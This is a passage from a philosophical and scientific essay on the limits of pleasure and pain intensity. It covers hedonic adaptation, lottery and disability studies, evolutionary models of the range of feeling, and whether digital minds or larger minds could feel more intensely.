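The order of feelings stays the same, but every difference shrinks to 40% of its former size. If the smallest difference the person can notice is 0.5, the number of noticeable steps falls from 40 to 16. Pearce's proposal therefore doesn't need a higher maximum, but without one the person will miss some differences that used to affect their choices, unless they become able to notice smaller ones.

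Critics object that people need pain to warn them of injury, and life without it is dangerous. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three Bedouin sisters aged 3 to 15 who had bitten off the tips of their tongues, pulled out their own teeth, and suffered burns, fractures and bone infections. *Case Report: Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a 42-year-old man who had destroyed several joints through injuries he hadn't felt. Mckenzie and colleagues cite a series of 35 patients with another inherited form of pain insensitivity, which also prevents sweating. Together, these patients needed 358 procedures.

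The claim, cited by Rethink Priorities, that people who feel no pain almost always die young is too strong. Cox and colleagues noted no reported increase in early death in the families they studied, and Cameron was fit and active at nearly seventy, though she had arthritis and many scars.

Pearce can fairly reply that these people lost the signal altogether, whereas he wants to replace it. In his scheme, a hand would feel much less good on a hot stove than off it. Asymbolia is a harder case for him, because the patients still received the signal and knew what it meant, yet didn't protect themselves. But being hurt didn't make them feel any worse, and in Pearce's scheme it would. Nobody has tested whether a drop from great to moderate pleasure would make a child let go of a knife as quickly as pain does.

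## Hedonic adaptation and the levels people can sustain

Pearce's gradients of bliss would have to last a lifetime, but most human pleasures wear off. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, in which a feeling fades back towards a baseline even though its cause persists. Several processes produce it, and they don't all limit the same thing.

### Tolerance and opponent processes

Morphine and heroin switch on opioid receptors, which are proteins on the surface of neurons. If the drug keeps arriving, enzymes inside the neuron alter the receptors so that they respond less, and the neuron may pull some of them inside. This receptor desensitization is one cause of tolerance, in which the same dose has a weaker effect. In the normalization formula, tolerance could raise $\sigma$, so that a larger dose would restore the old effect, or lower $R_{\max}$, so that no dose would. Users can't safely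 test this by raising the dose, because a large enough dose stops their breathing.

The neuron also strengthens the chemical signals that the drug suppresses. When the drug wears off, these signals overshoot, which helps cause withdrawal. In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, Solomon and Corbit (1974) proposed that the brain opposes many strong feelings, pleasant and unpleasant, in a similar way. A stimulus sets off a quick process, $a$, which produces the feeling. Process $a$ then triggers a slower process, $b$, with the opposite effect, and the person feels the difference, $a-b$. When the stimulus ends, $a$ stops almost at once but $b$ lingers, so the person has the opposite feeling for a while. Repetition leaves $a$ much the same but makes $b$ start sooner, grow stronger and last longer.

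The theory is qualitative, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a drug acts for ten minutes and $a$ climbs to 100 in the first half minute. While the drug acts, $b$ grows towards a maximum $K$, and afterwards it decays:

$$b(t)=K\left(1-e^{-t/\tau_1}\right)\ \text{during},\qquad b(t)=b(10)\,e^{-(t-10)/\tau_2}\ \text{after}$$

For a first-time user, let $K=40$ and let both time constants, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, be 4 minutes. For a regular user, let $K=90$, $\tau_1=1$ minute and $\tau_2=20$ minutes.

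| Moment | First-time user feels | Regular user feels |
|---|---|---|
| Half a minute in (the peak) | 95 | 65 |
| 2 minutes in | 84 | 22 |
| 10 minutes in | 63 | 10 |
| Just after the drug stops | −37 | −90 |
| 10 minutes later | −3 | −55 |
| 60 minutes later | 0 | −4 |

Adding up the moments gives the first-time user a net total of about +575 units and the regular user about −1,640. The regular user's peak is a third lower than the first-time user's, but her worst moment is more than twice as bad. Adaptation can therefore produce extreme feelings as well as dampen them. Solomon and Corbit describe long-term opiate users who feel only normal after a dose and suffer agony without one.

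Heart rates provide some evidence of adaptation that doesn't depend on anyone's ratings. When experimenters first gave dogs ten-second electric shocks, some dogs' hearts sped up by 150 beats a minute. After the shock, the heart rate often fell to 20 or 30 beats below normal and took up to a minute to recover. Several sessions later, the shock barely raised the heart rate, but in some dogs the rate fell afterward by more than 50 beats and took two to five minutes to recover. Parachutists' emotions change in a similar way with experience. Novices go from terror to a stunned calm, while experienced parachutists go from tension to exhilaration that can last for hours.

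Learning could explain part of this, since both the dogs and the parachutists had found out that the ordeal would end. The theory also fits some pleasures badly. It predicts opposite feelings during and after exercise, but people often feel better than usual at both times.

### Shifting reference levels and prediction errors

A feeling can also fade because people compare their situation with what they are used to. Let $x$ be how good someone's circumstances are and $r$ her reference level. If she feels $x-r$, and $r$ moves halfway towards $x$ each year, a pay rise worth 10 units feels like 10 in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. If she lost the rise after many years, she would feel about −10, though her circumstances would be no worse than before she got it.

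On this account, a person can feel permanently good only if her circumstances keep improving. With the same numbers, circumstances that improved by 10 units every year would produce a steady feeling of 20 for as long as the improvement continued. In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell gave the idea its popular name, the hedonic treadmill.

Reward prediction error is a similar comparison, but with an expectation about a particular event. If $V$ is the reward someone expects and $R$ the reward she gets, then

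$$\delta = R-V,\qquad V \leftarrow V+\alpha\delta,$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly the expectation changes. When a monkey gets juice unexpectedly, many of its dopamine neurons fire. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, they fire at the light instead and hardly respond to the juice. This is good evidence that the brain computes something like $\delta$. It is weaker evidence that pleasure fades in the same way, because dopamine is more closely linked to wanting than to liking. The monkey might enjoy the expected juice as much as ever.

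### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is a 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 lottery winners with a comparison group of 22 people and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. They concluded that the winners were no happier than the comparison group and that the accident victims were not much less happy. Popular accounts often go further. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* cites the study and answers "No" to whether a lottery can buy happiness.

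Groups of 22 are far too small to support that answer. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is very large for a survey of happiness. The researchers also questioned people only after the event, so they couldn't measure how much anyone had changed.

The result for accident victims was evidence against full adaptation. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, recalculated it and found that the victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group. If happiness follows a bell curve, the average victim was less happy than about 77% of the comparison group. Reviews of later studies of spinal cord injury found gaps of similar size. In one study, happiness was injured people's strongest emotion two months after the accident, but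 they could still have been less happy than before.

*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) is a much better test of how lottery prizes affect well-being. It analysed 3,362 survey responses from Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. It compared players only within groups in which chance alone decided who won how much, and the survey invitation didn't mention lotteries. The table gives the effect of each $100,000 won, after tax.

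| Measure | Effect in standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.016 | No |
| Mental health | 0.013 | No |

If the effects grow in proportion to the prize, a million dollars raises life satisfaction by about 0.7 points on a 0–10 scale and happiness by about 0.3. Detecting such a small effect on happiness would take about 600 people in each group, so Brickman's team had little chance of finding it.

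Lindqvist and colleagues found no sign that lottery winners' gain in life satisfaction shrinks with time, which counts against the hedonic treadmill. But the effects on happiness and mental health, which come closer to measuring how people feel, might be zero. The survey began five years after the most recent win, so it can't show whether winners had an early burst of joy that faded or never felt much better.

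### Baselines that move

Diener and colleagues dispute the original treadmill theory's claim that people return to neutral, because in about three quarters of the samples they reviewed, people reported more positive than negative feeling. They also reject the idea that everyone shares a single baseline. Personality predicts well-being much better than income or age does, and part of the variation in well-being is genetic. Psychologists call a person's own baseline her set point.

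Pleasant and unpleasant feelings may have separate set points. In an Australian study that followed people for eight years, the correlation between their first and last reports was 0.48 for negative feelings and 0.23 for positive ones. A stable tendency to feel bad seems more common than a stable tendency to feel good, although a noisier measure of positive feelings would produce the same pattern.

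Nor is the set point fixed. Over 17 years of a German survey, 24% of people had significantly different life satisfaction in the last five years than in the first five, and 9% had changed by about two standard deviations or more. The same survey shows that the effects of major events last for very different lengths of time:

- **Marriage** raised life satisfaction, but on average the gain soon disappeared.
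- **Widowhood** caused a large drop. People took about eight years to recover, and even then not quite completely.
- **Unemployment and divorce** were also followed by long-lasting changes in life satisfaction.
- **Disability** caused a drop with very little recovery, according to this survey and another that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after its onset. Those whom officials certified as completely disabled ended up 1.2 standard deviations below their earlier level.

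Differences between countries also suggest that people do not fully get used to their wealth. Diener and colleagues report that a country's wealth strongly predicts how happy its people are, while growth in wealth has inconsistent effects.

### Pain that does not fade

Chronic pain is one of the clearest cases of weak adaptation. People stop noticing a smell after a few minutes, but an arthritic hip can hurt for decades. Central sensitization can make pain worse while the injury stays the same, whereas the pleasure of an opioid fades with repeated use. A patient who takes morphine for chronic pain may therefore adapt to the relief but not to the pain. An unhealed injury is still a danger, so evolution selected less strongly for pain that fades.

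This asymmetry affects how good or bad a life can be overall. If ecstasy fades within minutes and agony doesn't, people could spend far longer near the bottom of their range than near the top, even if the two ends were equally far from neutral. But many chronic pain conditions come and go, and the worst attacks of cluster headache end by themselves.

### Whether the feeling fades or the scale moves

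Most of the evidence for adaptation in people consists of ratings on a scale. After a happy event, someone's rating might return to 7 because the joy has faded, or because she now knows how good life can be and reserves 10 for something better than before. In the second case, she still feels as good as she did just after the event. This shift in the scale is likely if people set its ends by their own past experiences, as some do.

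Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, distinguishes scale norming, a change in what people mean by the points on a scale, from adaptation and from a change of reference point. For example, a newly promoted surgeon may get used to her job (adaptation). She may start comparing herself with more successful surgeons and feel worse (a change of reference point). Or she may feel just as good but now think a 10 stands for a better life than it did before (scale norming). All three could lower her score by the same amount.

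One way to distinguish adaptation from a change in how people use the scale is to ask them to score their past again. Suppose someone scores her life 6 in both 1960 and 1980, but says in 1980 that her life in 1960 deserved only a 4. On her 1980 scale, her life has improved by two points, though her original answers show no change. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, used current and retrospective answers from American surveys to correct for changes in the scale. Reported happiness in the United States had stayed roughly flat while the country grew richer, which economists call the Easterlin paradox. After the correction, well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, in step with income, health and education. Changes in the scale may also explain why Ukrainians report about as much life satisfaction as they did before the war.

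The correction can't settle whether feelings fade, because it assumes that they don't. In a 2024 presentation of the work, Prati and Senik contrast the treadmill with rescaling and say that they assume rescaling. The woman in the example might instead have felt a 6 in both years and remember 1960 as worse than it was. In an earlier study, Prati and Senik (2022) found that people on average understate how happy they used to be and exaggerate how much they have improved, while unhappy people exaggerate their decline. If most people in a country are fairly happy, these errors could create an apparent improvement where there was none.

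Evidence that doesn't depend on rating scales shows that some fading is real. A change in what people mean by a 10 can't explain a slower heart rate in dogs, or why long-term opioid users can survive doses that would kill a first-time user. If a chronic pain patient's idea of the worst possible pain grows over the years, her ratings should drift down, so steady high ratings suggest that the pain has not faded and may have got worse. There is no comparable check for marriage and widowhood, where real fading and changes in how people use the scale may both contribute.

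### What adaptation limits

Adaptation limits how good people can feel over long periods more than how good they can feel in a moment. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy defend their hypothesis on this basis, arguing that even if everyone returned to a baseline, an intense experience would be no less intense while it lasted. They also mention that people can come to enjoy some things more with exposure, as wine connoisseurs do.

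The separation isn't complete, since repetition lowered the regular user's peak from 95 to 65. But the first dose shows how intense a feeling the brain can produce, and Solomon and Corbit expect $b$ to weaken again after a long break. An estimate of the human maximum should therefore rely on people's first or rare experiences rather than frequently repeated ones.

The sustained average can be far below the peak. Suppose someone feels 100 for ten minutes and 1 for the rest of a sixteen-hour day. Her average is about 2. A being that could stay at 100 all day would have an average about 50 times as high. Removing adaptation could therefore increase welfare greatly even if the intensity range stayed the same.

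Shulman and Bostrom note that hunger regulates the pleasure of food, libido regulates the pleasure of sex, and boredom and tolerance weaken most repeated rewards. They argue that engineers could loosen these restrictions in a digital mind so that intense pleasure lasts. They think the same change would be harder to make in humans, because it might require brain surgery or fine-tuned drugs, and a drastic change might destroy traits that people value in themselves.

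An objection is that a mind without adaptation may stop learning. Suppose that pleasure is the prediction error $\delta$, and an engineer fixes it at 10. If the learning rate is one half, the mind's estimate of an activity's value rises by 5 with each repetition. Starting from zero, the estimate reaches 100 after twenty repetitions, although the activity is worth only 10. The mind would choose this activity over much better options and have no reason to try anything else.

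The objection is much weaker if pleasure follows the reward $R$ instead. The error can then shrink to zero as the mind learns what to expect, while the pleasure stays at 10. Engineers could also add a constant amount of pleasure that plays no part in learning, so that the mind feels $B+\delta$. Most people already have a baseline above neutral and learn well, but their baselines are modest. If Weber's law held for pleasure, with a smallest noticeable change of 3%, a mind at 100 would miss any change smaller than 3, including some it needed to notice.

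Boredom also leads people to explore, so a mind that never got bored might need some other reason to look for something better. Wanting could be that reason, since it can change separately from liking. A digital mind might feel drawn to new things without enjoying the old ones any less, but nobody knows whether wanting and liking would still change separately at levels of pleasure far above the human baseline.

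## Why evolution would limit the range of feeling

Boredom and drug tolerance make more sense if feelings spread because of how they made animals behave than if feelings existed to make life pleasant. In *Biological welfare economics*, Burnham and Phelan (2023) argue that natural selection shaped every human emotion solely through its effect on reproductive success. If so, the human range of feeling may be modest because a wider one wouldn't have left our ancestors with more descendants. This explanation works only if strong feelings have some disadvantage and weaker ones guide behavior equally well.

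### Happiness as a measuring instrument

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker modelled happiness as a tool for ranking actions in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). Rayo and Becker's 2005 draft of the paper describes a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. She sees where the fruit and the dangers are, chooses a plan, such as climbing a particular tree, and brings home an amount $y$ that depends partly on luck. She then feels happiness $V(y)$. Before setting out, she compares plans by how happy she expects each to make her. The model makes four main assumptions:

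1. Luck has a single most likely value, as in a bell curve, and it works the same way whichever plan she chooses.
2. Natural selection favours the happiness function that brings in the most fruit on average. Fruit stands for anything that helped our ancestors reproduce, including health, wealth and sex.
3. Happiness has a lowest and a highest level, perhaps because a brain has a finite number of neurons. We can call these levels 0 and 1.
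4. She can't rank two plans if the happiness she expects from them differs by no more than a small amount, $\varepsilon$. She picks at random among the plans that seem as good as the best one.

If the gatherer could detect any difference in happiness, however small, she would choose the best plan under any function in which more fruit brings more happiness. If happiness had no limits, it could rise so steeply with each extra fruit that she would notice even tiny differences between plans. But when she can't detect very small differences and happiness can rise by only 1 in total, it matters at which amounts of fruit it rises.

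To find the best place, compare the best plan, $B$, with a slightly worse one, $W$. If $f_B(y)$ and $f_W(y)$ are the probability densities of each harvest under the two plans, the difference in expected happiness is

$$\int V(y)\,[f_B(y)-f_W(y)]\,dy.$$

The two curves have the same shape, but the curve for $B$ sits further to the right, so they cross once. Harvests above the crossing point are more likely under $B$ than under $W$, and those below it are less likely. The difference is therefore largest if happiness is 1 above the crossing point and 0 below it. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, she confuses the best plan only with plans that are nearly as good, and the crossing point approaches the best plan's average harvest. In the limit, she should feel as good as possible when her harvest is at least that average, and as bad as possible when it is smaller.

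For example, suppose the best plan brings in 100 fruits on average, luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. The table shows how much worse another plan must be before she can tell it apart from the best one.

| How happiness rises from 0 to 1 | Smallest shortfall she notices |
|---|---|
| Evenly, from 0 to 1,000 fruits | 20 fruits |
| Evenly, from 70 to 130 fruits | 1.2 fruits |
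| All at once, at 100 fruits | 0.5 fruits |
| All at once, at 150 fruits | None, so every plan seems equally good |

Now suppose the trees have a very good year, and the best plan brings in 150 fruits on average. If her happiness still jumps at 100, she will be as happy as she can be almost every day. But she won't be able to tell the best plan from one that averages 121, so she will often choose badly. She would choose better if the jump moved to 150, although she would then be happy only half the time, as she was before the good year.

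In the model, this is why feelings adapt. If conditions this season resemble last season's, last season's harvest is the best guide to what she can achieve, so it becomes her new reference point. If weather affects everyone, her neighbours' harvests are informative too, so she compares herself with them. The model also predicts that people get used to their neighbours' success, so a neighbour who has always been richer should bother her less than one who has just overtaken her.

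Real feelings come in degrees, and Rayo and Becker show that the all-or-nothing jump softens into an S-shaped curve if any departure from neutral harms the body. In one version, happiness above neutral is the cube root of how much better someone does than expected. Doing 1 unit better than expected then raises happiness 1 unit above neutral, and doing 8 units better raises it only 2 units.

### The model assumes a maximum

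*Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (2004), an earlier draft of Rayo and Becker's paper, calls the upper and lower limits on happiness the central assumption of its theory and doesn't derive them from anything else. Selection in the model favours a wider range, because a wider range makes plans easier to tell apart. Rayo and Becker argue that the range will stop growing once the drawbacks of further growth become too great, for instance because the brain's reward centres would need more resources. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how large these drawbacks are, so we can't use the model to predict how wide the range should be.

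It doesn't even tell us whether happiness at the top of the range is mild or overwhelming. If the range has width $L$ and luck has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the smallest shortfall she notices with the best happiness function is roughly

$$2.5\,\sigma\,\frac{\varepsilon}{L}.$$

Doubling the width of a forager's range of feeling improves her choices exactly as much as halving the smallest difference in feeling she can detect. So one forager could feel a thousand times as strongly as another and make the same choices, as long as the smallest difference she could detect was also a thousand times as large.

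### Too faint to motivate, too strong to function

In Rethink Priorities' report, Schukraft argues that selection wouldn't produce animals whose feelings are all extraordinarily weak, because such feelings would motivate them poorly and so give them no advantage. Schukraft is responding to some animal advocates who think that an insect's worst sensation is a tiny fraction as intense as the worst human suffering.

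One objection is that feelings compete only with other feelings in the same animal. If all of an insect's feelings are faint, a faint pain can still outweigh the others. The forager model supports this objection, provided that the insect can tell its faint feelings apart. Schukraft answers that intensity and motivation normally go together. We would be puzzled by a person in extreme pain who wasn't motivated to escape it, and we would think something was wrong with someone desperate to avoid a mild pain. Anyone who thinks insects have strong motives but faint feelings therefore needs to explain how evolution separated motivation from intensity.

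But our sense that more intense feelings motivate more strongly comes from human lives, in which a stronger pain has to override weaker feelings. This is weak evidence about an animal whose whole scale of intensity might be different. The argument for a lower limit on intensity therefore seems weak, unless the limit is relative to how finely the animal can tell its feelings apart.

A better argument is that feelings can be too strong. Animals constantly weigh needs against each other. Hermit crabs, for example, will leave a shell to escape an electric shock, but they put up with stronger shocks to stay in a shell they like. Schukraft suggests that good and bad feelings let animals compare different needs on a single scale. Severe pain can take over a person's attention so completely that they can do nothing else, so an animal that felt agony whenever it was hungry would be easy for predators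 to catch.

However, this argument only rules out animals whose feelings are always extreme. An animal on fire has nothing more important to think about, so agony at that moment needn't make its decisions any worse. The argument limits how often an animal should feel extreme pain much more than it limits how bad that pain can be.

An animal's way of life could also affect its range of feeling. Predators prefer injured prey, so selection has favoured prey that hide their pain. Some species may have become better at hiding it, while others may have come to feel less. In highly social animals, selection may have had the opposite effect. Barbara Finlay and Supriya Syal suggest that humans came to feel pain in some situations that don't hurt other primates, because visible distress brought help.

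### Widening the range or refining it

An animal that needs to rank more dangers could evolve either worse pains or finer distinctions between the pains it already has. If it feels pain at intensities of 0, 1 and 2, it could add intensities of 3 and 4, or of 0.5 and 1.5. Either change gives it five levels, and either could let it put the most urgent danger first.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim, who developed the scale from annoying to excruciating pain, have argued since 2025 that biologists should consider the drawbacks of both stronger pain and finer distinctions between levels of feeling. Stronger pain probably requires more neurons to respond and uses more energy. It also sets off stress responses throughout the body, which can interfere with feeding, reproduction and immunity if they last. Finer distinctions require circuits that can hold and compare many levels of feeling. In both cases, the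 extra capacity should persist only if its benefits to the animal outweigh these drawbacks.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim consider four possibilities, in which an animal's range of feeling is narrow or wide and has few or many levels. They are confident only about humans, who have a wide range with many levels. They suspect that the earliest animals with feelings had a narrow range and few levels, because simple animals have few choices to make. But they accept that these animals might have had only a few levels of pain, all of them severe.

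Extreme pain could help an animal by overriding hunger, sex and everything else in an emergency, and by teaching it to avoid the worst dangers. But it helps only if the animal can do something about the danger and lives long enough to use what it has learned. A violent reaction also doesn't require intense pain, since reflexes are fast and involve no feeling, and an animal could react violently to mild pain. So Alonso and Schuck-Paim think we shouldn't assume that thrashing insects are in agony. The biologist Richard Dawkins, however, has suggested that a less intelligent animal might need more pain to learn the same lesson. Both suggestions are reasonable, and we can't choose between them without knowing how learning depends on the intensity of feeling.

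Critics have questioned whether extreme pain reduces an animal's fitness more than mild pain does. One critic imagines two simple animals that feel nothing until they are about to starve, when one feels agony and the other mild discomfort. Neither has competing feelings, so discomfort is enough to make finding food the top priority. Both animals search equally hard and have the same number of offspring. If agony doesn't reduce fitness more than discomfort does, selection can't favour either animal, and chance decides which kind becomes common. Agony would then resemble the human chin, which may have no use but does no harm.

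Alonso and Schuck-Paim accept that this could happen but doubt that it is typical, because agony probably involves more of the nervous system. The critic answers that this hardly matters in a life-or-death emergency, because the animal has no better use for its resources. False alarms are a better reason to think that selection would limit agony. If an animal sometimes felt starving when it wasn't, agony would distract it from mating or watching for predators, while discomfort might not. The strength of this effect depends on how often false alarms occur, which nobody has measured.

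Extreme pain could also be a side effect of how nerves work. If nerve fibres fire in proportion to damage, a terrible injury produces a very strong signal, even if a weaker one would have been enough. Most animals with such injuries probably died anyway, so selection would have had little opportunity to reduce their pain. Alonso and Schuck-Paim reply that fires, predators and serious wounds threatened every generation, so selection would have favoured even a slightly better chance of survival.

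Cluster headaches are a problem for the view that selection keeps pain close to what is useful, because they don't seem to warn of any injury. They may have persisted because they are rare, or because the system that produces them is useful in other ways. But they show that people can feel extreme pain that has no obvious benefit when it occurs.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim propose directly measuring how much energy different species use to process pain. A large difference between two closely related species would be informative. But we would still need a way to convert energy into felt intensity, and a species might be using the extra energy to make finer distinctions rather than to feel more intense pain.

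### Why pain might be stronger than pleasure

Selection may also have limited pleasure more than pain. Shulman and Bostrom use this idea to support their claim that digital minds could feel much better than humans. Their argument has five steps:

1. Stronger pleasures and pains produce stronger efforts to get or avoid something.
2. Selection tends to adjust feelings so that animals make about the right amount of effort for their reproductive success.
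3. Humans can lose reproductive success much faster than they can gain it. A few moments in a fire can kill someone and cost them all their future children, whereas no single meal or sex act matters nearly as much per second.
4. Selection therefore had reason to produce pains that are more intensely motivating per second than any pleasure.
5. Engineers don't have to respect this difference, so they could design minds whose pleasures are as rewarding as the worst torments are punishing.

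Some invented numbers show how large the difference in step 3 might be. Suppose a woman can expect to have two more children who survive to adulthood, and a fire would kill her in one minute. The fire lowers her expected number of surviving children by two per minute. If sex lasts ten minutes and has a 3% chance of leading to pregnancy, and half of all pregnancies produce a child who survives, sex raises that number by 0.0015 per minute. The loss is more than a thousand times as fast as the gain.

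It doesn't follow that burning feels a thousand times as bad as sex feels good. The argument depends on step 1, and the two starving animals show why that step is uncertain. Pain has to draw attention away from competing feelings, but it might only need to be slightly stronger than they are. The move from step 4 to step 5 also needs support. If selection never favored extreme pleasure, its absence from human life is no evidence that it is impossible, but that doesn't show that any mind could have it.

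In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding responds to the related argument that people give suffering too much moral weight because evolution made human pains stronger than human pleasures. His main reply is the moral claim that happiness can't make up for suffering even if the two are equally intense, but he also challenges several of the argument's factual steps.

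He considers whether step 3 is wrong because a very powerful person could have an enormous number of children, which might be a bigger gain than death is a loss. He doesn't find this fully convincing, since having many children takes continual effort, while death ends everything at once. He has more sympathy for the objection that cravings, rather than pleasure, may draw people towards reproductive gains, and that what people call pleasure may be the relief when a craving stops. In that case, complete contentment would be the best possible feeling, and engineering couldn't produce a better one. Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has experienced the jhanas, MDMA and 5-MeO-DMT, and still denies that pleasure is anything positive.

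The relief theory explains hunger and itching well, but it does not easily explain ecstatic seizures, which can overwhelm people with bliss even if they weren't craving anything before. Vinding could reply that everyone always has some slight unease, which the seizure removes. But then the patients' bliss would be only as great as their unease had been, and it is hard to believe they were so uncomfortable without noticing.

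Vinding also points out that most people have felt neither the greatest possible pleasure nor the worst possible suffering. If this makes our own experience a poor guide to how good a mind could feel, the same is true of how bad it could feel.

### Minds that did not evolve

If strong feelings are harmful to the animals that have them, selection can explain why humans' range of feeling is no wider than was useful to their ancestors. But the harms that might have limited the range, such as lost meals, stress hormones and a weakened immune system, affect only living bodies. A digital mind wouldn't face them, so if it felt anything, its designers could give it a wider range than would have been useful to any animal.

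They could also place the whole range above neutral, as Pearce proposes. The forager's choices depend only on differences in happiness, so selection that works only through choices does not tend to do this.

It may be just as easy to create extreme suffering. A computer program can store a penalty of 1,000 as easily as a penalty of 1, and engineers who want a system never to break a certain rule may choose a very large penalty. A larger penalty need not mean a stronger feeling, because the scale of these numbers is arbitrary. But if intensity did grow with the penalty, nothing like hunger or exhaustion would limit it. Engineers could often get the same behavior by using finer distinctions between mild penalties.

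Vinding warns that digital minds might come under selection again. If they competed with each other and extreme suffering made them work harder, the minds that suffered most might win. This depends on whether suffering motivates better than mild discomfort, which the case of the two starving animals calls into question.

Knutsson disputes much of Shulman's case for treating pleasure and pain as symmetrical, but he doesn't dispute that someone could produce beings that feel more of both than any human. The evolutionary arguments give no reason to doubt that this is possible. They concern how much feeling was useful to animals that had to find food, escape predators and raise young, so any limit that applies to all minds would need another source.

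## Arguments that intensity has a built-in maximum

Feelings might have a maximum intensity because of what intensity is, rather than because of how a particular mind is built, just as a room of any size can't be darker than completely dark.

### Feelings that take up all of a mind's attention

People can work through a mild headache, but a severe one stops them. In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom mention the idea that a feeling might take up all of a mind's attention and override every other concern, and that nothing could be more intense than that. The argument has two premises:

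1. A more intense feeling always takes up more of a mind's attention and overrides more of its concerns.
2. No feeling can take up more than all of a mind's attention or override more than all of its concerns.

One argument for a maximum is that more intense experiences always take up more attention, and nobody can give more than their full attention. Intensity and attention do usually rise together, but pain might keep getting worse after it has driven out every other thought. Similarly, a flood usually covers more houses as it rises, but it can keep getting deeper after every house in town is under water.

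The idea that the most intense feelings override all other concerns has a similar problem. If someone's other concerns have strengths from 1 to 10, a pain of strength 11 overrides them all, but so does a pain of strength 50. A maximum feeling would have to override every other concern the mind could possibly have, including every other feeling. Such a feeling would be the mind's strongest by definition, but it might not exist. There might instead be an endless series of feelings, each overriding the one before.

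Full attention doesn't require strong feeling. A chess player may notice nothing but the board yet enjoy the game only mildly. Someone who thinks attention limits intensity could reply that only the attention drawn by the goodness or badness of an experience counts, but this wouldn't rule out the experience becoming more intense after it has taken up all of a person's attention in this way.

The argument is strongest on the view that intensity is nothing more than the control a feeling has over a mind, because a pain that already had complete control could not become more intense. We could test this view on patients who are already in severe pain, for example by asking them to press a button whenever they hear a tone. Suppose a patient missed every tone during both a kidney stone and a cluster headache, and later said the headache was far worse. Both pains would seem to have taken all her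 attention, so intensity would seem to be more than control. But she might have misremembered, or the kidney stone might have left her some attention that the test didn't detect.

Shulman and Bostrom don't dispute the ceiling. They reply that a larger mind, being "more conscious", could plausibly contain "a greater amount" of maximally intense experience. In other words, they allow that intensity may have a cap and move the gain to the amount of experience. A bath at 40 °C holds more heat than a cup of tea at 40 °C, but it isn't hotter. We can add their idea to the earlier formula for total welfare by giving each mind $k$ a size $s_k$:

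$$V=\sum_k \int s_k\,v_k(t)\,dt,\qquad v_k(t)\le v_{\max}$$

A mind of size 1,000 at the maximum then adds as much to the total as a thousand minds of size 1. The reply therefore protects the claim that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, but not the more speculative claim, to which the footnote is attached, that they could feel a bliss no human brain can produce.

It is also unclear how one mind could contain more agony without feeling worse. In *Narrow Hedonism*, Tännsjö (2007) treats how good or bad someone feels as a feature of their whole experience at a time. On this view, if the extra agony makes the giant mind's whole experience feel worse, its intensity had not reached a maximum. If it doesn't, the extra agony makes no difference to how the mind feels. Shulman and Bostrom could accept the second possibility, because a thousand people in agony suffer more in total than one,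 even if none of them feels worse than that one person. But the giant mind would then be more like a thousand minds than one, and whether large minds are like that depends on how experience grows with the size of a mind.

### Intensity as a share of a mind

Another argument for a cap is that intensity is relative to the mind that has the feeling. In Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant*, Brian Tomasik notes that he has almost a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly, so stubbing his toe may activate more nerve tissue than an electric shock that kills the fly. The stubbed toe hardly matters to him, but the fly's pain may be the most overwhelming thing in its world.

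He gives the example of Harry, a human doing jumping jacks to music. Harry's knee begins to hurt, and he wonders whether to stop. A minute later the pain signals have dropped to a tenth of their earlier level, and he carries on. Sam, a snail, is crawling towards an object that arouses him. An experimenter shocks him, and he recoils at once. The table uses Tomasik's numbers.

| Situation | Pain signals | Enjoyment signals | Pain as a share of the total |
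|---|---|---|---|
| Harry, when his knee first hurts | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Harry, a minute later | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| Sam, during the shock | 50 | 5 | 91% |

If intensity depends on the absolute number of signals, Sam's shock is only as bad as the twinge Harry ignores, but if it depends on the share, Sam's shock is the worst pain in the table.

However, this share can't be the right measure, because it depends on the music. If Harry turned the music off and stopped enjoying himself, 50 pain signals would make up 100% of the total, and a twinge he barely noticed would count as the worst pain possible. A better relative account compares the signal with the most that the mind could produce. The next table shows this comparison for three minds, using invented numbers and assuming that every active unit counts equally.

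| | Ant | Human | Giant mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units available for pain | 100 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Worst pain, absolute account | 100 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Worst pain, relative account | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pain from 100 active units, absolute account | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pain from 100 active units, relative account | 100% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |

On the absolute account, the giant mind could suffer a thousand times as intensely as a human, and a larger mind could suffer more still. On the relative account, the human and both larger minds have the same maximum, just as a phone and an electric car can both be fully charged. Some minds might still feel more strongly than humans if human brains never use their full capacity. But if the worst human agony used 20% of that capacity, no mind could feel more than five times that intensity.

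The philosopher Peter Vallentyne, whom Tomasik quotes, leans towards the absolute account. He thinks humans presumably have a much greater capacity for pain and pleasure than mice, because they plausibly have more of the relevant neurons and receptors. Tomasik adds that hedonic hotspots take up about a cubic centimetre in humans and a cubic millimetre in rodents, a thousandfold difference. But the extra neurons might make feelings more finely graded rather than stronger.

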